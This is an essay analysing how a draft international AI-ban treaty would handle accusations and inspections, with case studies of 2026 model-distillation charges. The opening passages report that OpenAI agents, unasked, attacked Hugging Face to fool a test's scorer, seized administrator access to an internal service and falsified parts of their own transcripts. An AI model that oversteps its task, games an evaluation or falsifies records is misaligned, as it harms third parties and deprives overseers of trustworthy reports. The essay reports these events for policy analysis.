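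The review is valuable mainly as evidence of motive. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers, as early accounts had claimed. METR did not independently confirm that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, chose the dates to examine and could redact non-public information, and checking OpenAI's investigation was outside METR's remit. Hugging Face's matching records are better confirmation because they came from the victim.

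METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents under investigation did this without anyone at the company asking them to, whereas investigators usually worry that the accused state or company will tamper with the logs.

### If the victim had been a rival's laboratory

Suppose the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory whose analysts had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records on 16 July. They would have had a highly skilled attacker, a trail to an American company, and a target that American intelligence would have wanted to access. If they had asked OpenAI about it on 18 July, the company would probably have denied any involvement, in good faith but wrongly.

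A suspicious government could also have read the customer enquiry OpenAI made on 17 July as an attempt to learn how much the victim knew. OpenAI's explanation on 21 July, that the agents had done it by themselves, would have sounded like a weak cover story, especially since OpenAI called it the first known case of its kind.

A rough calculation shows how a careful analyst could go wrong. Suppose that before finding the server name, the analyst puts the chance of a deliberate American operation at 70 per cent, of a third party framing the Americans at 25 per cent, and of an accident involving runaway agents at 5 per cent. Suppose also that a professional operator would leave such a clue 10 per cent of the time, someone framing the company 20 per cent, and runaway agents 50 per cent. The calculation below multiplies each starting probability by the chance of leaving the clue, then divides each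 result by their total.

| Explanation | Before the clue | Chance of leaving the clue | After the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate American operation | 70% | 10% | 48% |
| Third party framing the company | 25% | 20% | 34% |
| Accident | 5% | 50% | 17% |

The clue more than triples the probability of an accident, but an accident remains the least likely explanation. These figures are invented, and another analyst would choose different ones, but most governments in July 2026 would have given an accident a low starting probability because nothing quite like it had happened before.

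The Chinese government would probably have identified the right company but wrongly blamed the American state. No published evidence suggests that any official ordered the attack. If the government had waited until five days after the disclosure, it would have reached a much better answer, but only because OpenAI investigated itself and published the result. In reality, Delangue worked with OpenAI for a day and then said he believed there was no malicious intent. A company accused by a rival state might be less willing, or less free, to open its records.

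### Intent, negligence and accident

A violation is intentional if someone meant to commit it or ordered it. It is negligent if nobody meant it to happen but the people in charge took too little care, and accidental if it happened despite reasonable care.

OpenAI describes its agents' actions as "unintended", and the transcripts support this. They record the agents' reasons for joining the attack, and METR describes agents that joined despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. An investigator looking for a human order would want to see those instructions first.

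OpenAI's own account makes negligence easier to argue. On 27 June an alert led staff to unexpected activity by agents taking the same kind of test, and the staff let the test continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The events that led to the attack began the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

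Experts disagreed about whether to describe the AI as acting on its own. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to that description because people had decided to switch off the safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the system had carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both can be right, since agents can choose a target that nobody gave them while their operators fail to contain them properly. On the published evidence, negligence seems a better description than pure accident.

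An AI agent could violate a ban without any human intending it. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, so a run counts even if no person started it. Suppose an agent in a permitted facility trains an existing model further to improve its results. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for such training in about 28 hours. The operator might not notice by then, since OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

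Under the draft, an accuser would only have to prove that an unauthorised run had exceeded the limits within the accused state's jurisdiction, not that the violation was intentional. Scher and colleagues want accidents covered because a superintelligence built by mistake would be as dangerous as any other. But if the duty to prevent violations means only reasonable care, the accuser would also have to show that the state was negligent.

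A good practical reason to leave intent out of the definition of a breach is that if accidents were excused, any guilty government could blame its agents, and disproving this would take extensive access. According to The Decoder, METR says independent investigators should be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Few states would give a rival that much access.

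Strict rules could discourage honesty. OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, but a state that expected the same punishment for an accident as for a secret weapons programme would have good reason to keep quiet. METR acknowledged that its own report might similarly deter companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. A treaty could reduce this problem by treating every unauthorised run as a breach but considering intent when choosing the remedy. The size and location of the run would be enough to justify closer monitoring or shutting down the chips. Before imposing sanctions or using force, members should want evidence that the government ordered the run, or knew about it and let it continue.

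## How would a draft AI treaty handle an accusation?

Three articles of the MIRI draft cover accusations and the responses to them. Article X covers intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. Article XI sets out how members complain about each other. Article XII permits them to act against a violator, with force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues adapted much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Under their version, however, an accused superpower could block an inspection of its own territory, and its accuser could then attack without anyone else's approval.

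### The timetable

A member that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, the treaty's Director-General and its Executive Council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide a clarification within five days. If the accuser still has doubts, it can ask the Council for help. The Council may request more documents, hold closed technical meetings or send inspectors. A member with "credible information" about dangerous AI work can also request an inspection straight away, and the Council can propose one itself based on its technical staff's analysis.

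The table compares these rules with the CWC's, which come from two pages on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Step | MIRI draft | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a complaint | 36 hours | No deadline |
| Answering it | 5 days | 10 days |
| Council's decision on an inspection | No deadline | 12 hours to stop it |
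| Access to the site | 24 hours after the Council's decision | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country |
| Challenge inspections in one country | 20 a year | No limit |

Scher and colleagues cut the CWC's ten days for clarification to five because software changes quickly, and they think even five may be too long. They hope members will wait for a ruling before using force if the ruling comes fast enough. If the accuser complained on the day a 12-day run began in the hypothetical warehouse, and the Council decided right after the clarification, inspectors would enter on the sixth day, with the run half finished. But the Council has no deadline for its decision, and a week's delay would let the run finish.

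The accused would also have several days' warning. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can send elsewhere in under three minutes. While inspectors are on their way, the draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site. This is stricter than the CWC, which exempts people on foot and private cars, and it makes sense when the evidence fits in a pocket, but it would not stop anyone from sending the model over a network.

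The limit of 20 inspections a year protects a country from harassment, but it could also leave many alarms unchecked. In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored sites, inspectors got 585 alarms, most of them false. A country with a tenth of those sites would have about 58 alarms, nearly three times the limit.

### Who can stop an inspection?

A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Article III, which sets the Council's voting rules, does not require an accused member to recuse itself. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself.

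Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no ban would work without the two leading AI powers, and that neither would join if doing so harmed its security. They also expect each power to check the other with its own intelligence services, so neither has to rely on the Council. Article X requires the treaty's technical staff to share everything they collect, unfiltered, with both governments.

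The argument about joining is strong. The 1998 US law implementing the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. If a treaty denied the two powers a veto, they might use one anyway. But intelligence is a weaker substitute for inspections, because satellites cannot reliably show what chips are computing.

Excluding the accused from the vote would not solve the problem, because the Council has only two members. If China accused the United States and only the United States stood aside, China would approve its own request. If both stood aside, nobody would be left to vote.

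A larger Council would avoid this problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, has nearly the same articles but a Council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and members would elect ten other states. A simple majority could order an inspection, so no single state could block one. But eight other governments could then send inspectors into an American or Chinese military base, which would make both countries much less likely to sign.

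### What older treaties do

#### The chemical weapons rule

Scher and colleagues cite the CWC as their model for challenge inspections, but its voting rule is the reverse of theirs. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Only member states can request an inspection, not the OPCW's own staff, according to the law journal article *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*. The MIRI draft improves on this by letting the technical staff's analysis lead to an inspection.

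The default matters because many governments prefer to abstain, as ten did on Russia's biological weapons complaint in 2022. If 40 per cent of a council favoured an inspection, 20 per cent opposed it and 40 per cent abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the CWC, because only about 8 of the 41 members would vote to stop it and 31 are needed. In the fifteen-member council of the related AI draft, the same split would give six votes in favour, two short of the eight needed to approve the inspection.

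Despite this generous rule, no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the convention came into force. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for one. A Cuban charge about the American base at Guantánamo Bay did not lead to one either. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria and attributed about 98 per cent of them to Assad's government. No member requested a challenge inspection even over those attacks, though the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission gave members another way to investigate them.

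Several things probably discourage accusers. They have to supply the information behind their suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. Inspectors may arrive after a guilty state has removed the evidence, and a report that they found nothing would help that state. An accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) adds that formal complaints under the chemical and biological treaties create "a very public stage", and argues that governments build confidence more easily in private. The MIRI draft does fairly well on this point, because a complaint goes first to the accused, the Director-General and a very small Council.

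The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, blames Washington's reluctance to endanger agreements by challenging cheats. This is only partly convincing, because the State Department publicly accuses other countries of violations every year. It has been much more reluctant to request inspections that could test those accusations.

#### Special inspections in North Korea

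Under a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection without waiting for one member to accuse another. It can do so when a state's explanations and the routine visits do not give it enough information. If the state objects, the agency's 35-member Board can decide by majority that access is urgent.

Romania accepted a special inspection in 1992, when its post-revolutionary government wanted to reveal the previous government's secret plutonium work. North Korea refused one the following year. Samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more times than it had declared, and American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold waste from the separation. The IAEA asked to visit them in February 1993. North Korea called them military sites with no nuclear purpose, and on 12 March it announced that it would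 leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which only called on the country to cooperate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but postponed the question of the waste. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

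The Board's majority rule established that North Korea was refusing a legitimate request, although inspectors still did not get in. Other governments therefore did not have to decide for themselves whether the suspicion was serious enough to justify the request. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could refuse such a request by voting against it, without breaching the treaty.

#### The test-ban rule

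The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let any member request an on-site inspection to find out whether someone has exploded a nuclear device, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026). The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour. With the split described above, only about 20 would. Abstaining therefore helps the accused under the test ban and the accuser under the CWC.

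| Rule | What an inspection needs | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| CWC | Fewer than 31 of 41 Council members voting to stop it | No request by 2021 |
| IAEA special inspection | A request by the agency, which a majority of its Board can back | Romania accepted in 1992, North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 Council members in favour | None, as the treaty is not in force |
| MIRI draft | Agreement of both the United States and China | None |
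| If Anyone Builds It draft | 8 of 15 Council members in favour | None |

Negotiators gave the accused more protection in the test-ban treaty partly because an accuser could often show the Council a seismic signal from a worldwide network of sensors. An accuser under an AI ban would rarely have comparable evidence. If an inspection required 30 votes, the accuser would have to win them before anyone could see most of the evidence, which would be inside the building to be inspected.

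The test-ban text published by the CTBTO (2022), the organisation preparing to implement the treaty, also requires members not to abuse verification. If a state filed a frivolous or abusive request, the treaty's Council could make it pay the costs and suspend its right to file more. The CWC's Council can likewise consider charging an abusive accuser. The MIRI draft has no penalty for groundless requests, perhaps because a superpower could vote them down, though smaller members could not.

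### What an inspection gives away

An innocent state can still have good reasons to refuse inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it needs. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. If no level of access meets both conditions, both sides keep arming even though a deal would make them better off. In a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, Vaynman explained that information collected to check an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

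Scher and colleagues list Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, among the precedents for using force under their draft treaty. A month after the bombing, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A government that reads their commentary might well wonder whether inspectors would be choosing targets for military strikes.

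*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies make the problem worse. If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. If the technology is also used throughout a country's armed forces and economy, a close inspection reveals a lot of other information. AI chips have both properties. The same chips can train a prohibited model, run a permitted one or analyse spy photographs, and inspectors may have to examine the software to know which.

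The CWC deals with secrets through *managed access*, in which the accused state and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to banned chemicals. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent. Inspectors at a chemical plant lose little when the computers are logged off, but in a data centre most of the evidence is on the computers.

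An AI treaty would need an equivalent of the restricted chemical test, perhaps a device that reports how much training took place without copying the model or its data. The MIRI draft only requires inspectors to protect secrets and pass on relevant information. The technical staff must then share that information with both the United States and China. The related fifteen-member draft gives more protection to declared training runs, since its agency would share information about them only after finding a violation.

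Managed access would also make a refusal more informative. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a state is guilty, and that nine guilty states in ten would refuse an inspection. If *r* is the share of innocent states that would refuse, the probability of guilt after a refusal is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *r*).

If innocent states fear for their secrets and 60 per cent of them refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only from 30 to 39 per cent. If 30 per cent of them refuse, the probability rises to 56 per cent, and if good protection for secrets lowers that share to 5 per cent, it rises to 89 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how protecting an innocent state's secrets also helps its accusers, because a guilty state can no longer use the risk to its secrets as its best excuse for refusing.

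The choice of inspectors raises the same worry about spying. The CWC bars nationals of both the accuser and the accused from the team. A state can object to an inspector in advance, but it can't have one removed after it has been notified of an inspection, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The MIRI draft requires both sides to approve the inspectors, and its technical staff would help keep lists of approved people. This would reassure the accused, but the draft does not forbid a state from withdrawing its approval at the last minute. Copying the CWC's rule would close this gap with almost no downside.

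Intrusive inspections are still possible. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheavals, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, and that rivals who expect deception have sometimes risked an agreement with intensive verification at such times. The United States and China would certainly expect deception, so a ban might have to wait for such an upheaval.

### Acting alone on "credible evidence"

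Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, on "credible evidence" that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. These include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, with force as a last resort, but they don't need prior approval.

The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. It does not presume the same of someone who merely possesses undeclared chips, so evidence of a secret cluster should not be enough. An anxious government could still argue that 1,000 running chips showed an intention to start training imminently.

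The wording gives little guidance on how sure the attacker must be. An inspection requires "credible information" and an airstrike "credible evidence", but the draft defines neither term. Other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, must normally come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". When a prohibited run takes 12 days, an accuser could claim that almost every case is time-sensitive.

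Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits. They hope that making the threat explicit will deter violations and limit how states carry it out. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to prevent military conflict by offering states alternatives. Article XII bars members from using an attack to seize territory or change a government. An attacker must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

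These limits are worth having, and the public statement would give outsiders something definite to check. The claim that states would act anyway is a less persuasive defence of the article, because members promise not to retaliate for a Protective Action that meets its conditions. A government that might have hesitated to bomb a rival could therefore expect less opposition from other members. The promise also conflicts with the usual reading of the UN Charter, which takes priority over other treaties. The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack, however dangerous it may be.

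Afterwards the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. If the United States had bombed a Chinese data centre, both countries would have to agree on the answer, so either could block a finding that favoured the other. They would then continue to disagree about whether the no-retaliation rule protected the United States.

Under the draft, a country needs a rival's consent to send inspectors into the rival's building, but can bomb it on its own judgement. The mildest serious response is therefore harder to use than the most severe one, which reverses the rising scale of proof discussed earlier.

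The veto may be less useful to a cheating state than it seems, because blocking an inspection would alarm its opponent and give that opponent a legal argument for force. This might push both powers to accept inspections. But it works only if the threat of force is believable, and a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state over a warehouse is hard to believe. States might also make similar threats without a treaty, as proposals for deterrence by sabotage envisage.

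### One accusation, handled twice

Suppose the warehouse with the 1,000 missing H100s is in Nevada and China makes the accusation. It sends satellite images and a summary of the dealer's records but conceals how it got them.

In the *cooperative* case, the United States acknowledges the complaint the next day and sends its own officials to the building. On the fourth day it reports that a company there has been running an existing chatbot for customers without registering its chips. It thus admits the undeclared cluster but denies any prohibited training. China asks for an inspection, the United States agrees that evening, and inspectors whom both sides approved long ago go in on the fifth day.

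The inspectors count the chips in an afternoon. To check for prohibited training, they compare the company's customer records with its electricity meter readings. Suppose the chips were busy for all of the previous 60 days, a total of 1,440,000 chip-hours, and genuine records account for 90 per cent of them. The other 144,000 chip-hours are about half of what a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs, so the inspectors can rule out a complete run of that size in the building during those 60 days.

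They cannot rule out a smaller violation, because the missing hours would allow five times as much further training of an existing model as the draft permits. To rule it out, they would need records that account for more than 98 per cent of the chips' time, which few honest companies could provide. The Council agrees that the cluster was illegal and has the chips moved to a supervised site. China still has some doubts, but it can monitor those chips from now on.

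In the *uncooperative* case, the United States acknowledges the complaint after 35 hours. On the fifth day it replies that the building belongs to a military contractor, that the work is secret and that nothing prohibited has taken place. The CWC would require an answer with enough information to resolve the concern, and the accuser could ask for an expert group to examine what was missing. The MIRI draft requires only a "clarification", and the United States can claim to have given one.

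China asks for an inspection on the sixth day, and the United States votes against it. If China appealed to the UN Security Council, the United States would veto the request, much as Russia used its vetoes to end the inquiry into Syria's chemical attacks in 2017. If training began on the day of the complaint, it finishes before the end of the twelfth day, and the model can be sent out of Nevada a few minutes later.

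By then China has its original evidence and one refusal. If it first thought guilt 30 per cent likely and expects 30 per cent of innocent states to refuse, it should now put the probability of guilt at 56 per cent. With the invented losses used earlier, that is barely enough to justify sanctions and far below the 90 per cent needed for an airstrike. A Chinese leader who believed that the model could kill everyone might use a much lower threshold, and could call the evidence credible without misreading the draft.

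The procedure would work better if the warehouse were in a smaller country. If the United States and China agreed to inspect it, the host would have no vote and would have to open the building within 24 hours. A refusal would be a clear breach, as North Korea's was, and the two powers could respond by imposing sanctions or removing chips. But if the host were an ally of either power, that power could veto the inspection on its behalf.

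## Why might false charges about AI be easy to make and hard to refute?

In the imagined Nevada dispute, China sincerely suspected a violation. A government that knew the warehouse was harmless could have filed the same complaint with the same satellite images. If the United States had then refused an inspection, outsiders could not have told whether the complaint was sincere.

Accusations of AI cheating may suit propaganda for several reasons. The same chips can do permitted and prohibited work, so a photograph of a data centre is consistent with both innocence and guilt. Companies and armies normally keep their computing secret, so an accuser can always point to something hidden. The accused can rarely prove that a training run or a file does not exist, and trying to do so may mean revealing trade or military secrets.

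There is no AI ban on which to test this argument, but American and Chinese companies and governments spent much of 2026 trading charges about copied AI models. American officials also accused a Chinese company of obtaining restricted chips. No arms control treaty covers these matters, and many of the charges may be true. They are still useful examples because the accused would have had the same trouble clearing themselves even if they were innocent.

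### Copied answers and restricted chips

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The American complaint is that Chinese companies secretly did this to American models, against the owners' terms of use.

| 2026 | Charge | Evidence made public | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: three Chinese companies copied from its Claude models | Totals, methods and grounds for attribution | Beijing called such claims groundless |
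| April | White House: groups mainly in China copy American models on an industrial scale | A statement that the government had information | Embassy denial |
| July | White House: Moonshot AI copied Claude Fable 5 and obtained restricted Nvidia chips | A statement that the government had information | Denial of the copying |
| July and September | Chinese commerce ministry: American companies copy Chinese models | A general claim naming no company | Not needed if the models' licences allow it |
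| September | Three US agencies: six Chinese companies copied American models | Lists of models, dates and methods | Beijing called the charge groundless |

The February charge came with the fullest explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the activity to the three companies with "high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

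These are good grounds for attribution, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for them. The company said it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it published summaries rather than the logs. It had sound reasons to withhold the logs, which could expose customers' data and show the accused how to avoid detection next time. But secrecy makes it harder for an honest accuser to prove a charge and for an innocent defendant to refute one, so outsiders have trouble telling an honest charge from an invented one.

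Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It argued in the same post that the copying strengthens the case for limiting chip exports, a policy it already supported. This interest makes an independent check more valuable, though it does not make the charge false.

The White House published less. Its April memo referred to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as quoted by Lawfare, and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction foreign models built by "stealing from our great companies", Quartz (2026) reported. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios claimed to have information that Moonshot AI had distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

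Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls restrict, and had access to such chips in Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is closer to a charge under an AI ban than the copying accusation is, and it should be easier to check, because servers have serial numbers and suppliers, and Thai officials could visit a data centre. But in The Insider's account, Kratsios named a country and no building or seller, so nobody outside government could follow up the charge.

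China's commerce ministry answered that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence", in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry did not mention the chips, but it argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to be the result of copying. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is too short to build a model of K3's size from Fable's answers, but it may be enough for the last stage of training, so the timing does not rule out copying at that stage.

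The ministry also said, in a single sentence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, which made the two sides look equally guilty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry was both denying the copying and calling it widespread. In September the ministry said that Chinese models were open to American companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). If so, an American company that copied them would not be getting round a ban on access, which was what Anthropic had complained of.

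### Mistakes in a detailed charge

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), is much more specific. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, calls distillation the "core" of their AI strategy, and lists the American models that individual companies copied from.

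Some of the agencies' details cannot be right. They say DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and the agencies themselves say R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek did update both of its models later, so the agencies may have combined several periods. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied from, though OpenAI lets anyone download and build on it.

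This looks more like careless compilation than invention. DeepSeek may have done most of what the agencies describe, just as the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme regardless of what fell on the Hmong. But such errors make it easy for an accused state to dismiss the parts that are correct.

The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. They wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this alleges awareness, not direction. Under the ordinary law of state responsibility, awareness would not turn the copying into an act of the Chinese state. Awareness would be much more damaging under a treaty that forbids states to "permit" violations. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations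 and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

### What outsiders learned from K3

Researchers quickly objected that the government had given no evidence for its charge against Moonshot (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Outsiders could still query K3 itself, and a screenshot had spread online in which its output identified it as Claude.

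In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, researchers asked K3 who it was, with no other instructions. On 17 July it claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 runs. None of the six other models tested claimed a false identity unprompted. The paper also summarises a separate study in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got K3 to produce the dated technical names of Claude models, which the real Claude models never use for themselves.

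A model that misidentifies itself has not necessarily been trained by cheating, because innocent models do the same. *Some models don't identify with their official name* found that 38 of 102 models misidentified themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes says it is DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, according to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. In an experiment described in the same post, researchers trained open models on other models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every answer that named a model or a laboratory. Many of the trained models still began to identify as GPT or Claude.

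So a model that calls itself Claude has quite possibly learned from text that Claude wrote. But the internet has a lot of such text, and a developer can pick it up without opening fraudulent accounts. The technical name quoted from Greenblatt's study belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Fable, and programmers put such names in public code.

K3's style also fits the charge poorly. In the identity researchers' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a characteristic phrase about being honest "with you" in 88 per cent of its answers, while K3 used it in 11 per cent. The researchers conclude that their results do not prove distillation. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks copying from Claude was clearly part of K3's success but not close to all of it. That seems the most reasonable reading, though it is a judgement about K3's performance and not a check of the government's information.

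If Moonshot were innocent, it would have trouble proving it. It promised to publish K3's weights, but comparing them with Claude's would not show whether Moonshot had distilled Claude, because distillation copies a model's answers, not its weights. Moonshot could open its training data to inspectors, but this would give competitors one of its most valuable assets, and critics could still say it had left some files out.

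### Forged evidence and real evidence called fake

An accusation under an AI ban would rely more on computer logs, invoices and staff messages, which are mostly text, than on video, although worry about fabricated evidence often centres on realistic fake videos. People could forge such text records long before AI, but AI makes it easier to produce thousands of entries that are consistent with one another.

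In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents about a uranium sale from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. His staff had compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. A forger with current AI tools and a few real letters could avoid many of the mistakes that such a comparison reveals. Investigators would then depend more on records that the forger doesn't control, such as those of a bank or an electricity company. A forgery may also be exposed too late to matter, as happened before the invasion of Iraq.

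The owner of the logs in the accused state could change them. Even an honest owner might hand over false records, because AI agents may falsify their own transcripts without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did with parts of theirs.

An accuser can also spoil evidence without forging anything. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. If the altered answers end up on public websites, other developers may train on them, and an accuser who later finds the alterations in a model may take them for proof of copying. The Next Web objects that some of the suspected customers will be innocent and will get worse answers without knowing it.

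The reverse problem, sometimes called the *liar's dividend*, is that people who know evidence is easy to fake may refuse to believe real evidence. K3 was nearly an example. When the identity researchers repeated their test on 20 July, three days after the first, K3 gave its own name 10 times out of 10. If it had still been calling itself Claude 40 per cent of the time, the chance of that result would have been 0.6 per cent (0.6^10). The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

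Moonshot had fixed the fault by 20 July, so anyone who first tried K3 that day could sensibly have concluded that the screenshot was a fake. Moonshot had good reason to fix an embarrassing fault whether or not it was guilty, so the fix is little evidence either way. But because Moonshot ran the service, the only evidence of the earlier behaviour was what other people had saved. A state accused of prohibited training would have the same control over its data centre. It could call a genuine leaked log a forgery, and without the original computer it might be impossible to prove that the log was real.

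### Who would gain from a false charge?

A state that wants to leave a ban needs a reason that other members will accept, and a rival's cheating is the best one available. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. That charge was probably true, and NATO supported it. A government that just wanted to leave an AI ban could make a similar accusation, and if the evidence were secret, its allies might find it awkward to object.

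A company gains if inspectors disrupt a rival's work or learn how the rival does it. Moonshot's K3 cost customers several times less than its American competitors, according to The Insider, so American companies stood to benefit from sanctions on Moonshot whether or not the charge was true. Under a ban, a company could pass a weak tip about a foreign rival to its own government, which might pursue it in good faith.

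A violator can accuse others to draw attention away from itself. Russia answered the American missile charge with one about American launchers in Romania. The MIRI draft also allows only 20 challenge inspections in a country each year. A government friendly to the violator could use these up by requesting visits to harmless sites in the violator's country, although the United States and China would both have to approve each visit.

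Accusers also exaggerate charges they believe, which is probably more common than inventing charges. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that in September the US and Chinese governments were preparing for talks. Each had reason to make the other's conduct sound as bad as possible.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

A false charge can damage the accuser's reputation. Suppose other governments think a state is equally likely to be careful, in which case 90 per cent of its charges are true, or opportunistic, in which case 30 per cent are. They should then give its next charge a 60 per cent chance of being true. If inspectors show that one of its charges was false, the probability that the state is careful falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125, and its next charge has only a 37.5 per cent chance of being true.

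The figures are invented, but a loss of that size would deter a government that needed others to believe it later. However, the accuser loses much less if nobody can show that the charge was false, so concern for reputation deters least when a charge is hardest to refute. At the 2022 consultations, 42 states rejected Russia's claims about the Ukrainian laboratories, but Russia was still repeating them four years later.

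Powerful states may also not need to convince anyone that a charge is true before acting on it. Bessent threatened sanctions that the United States could impose by itself, and the MIRI draft would let a member bomb a data centre before any other government had examined its evidence.

A false charge about a named building is much easier to refute than one about a trained model that might be on a disk somewhere. Several governments and companies have satellites that could look for a very large data centre, so an accuser who invented one would risk quick exposure. An innocent state accused of running a smaller one could let inspectors in to count the chips.

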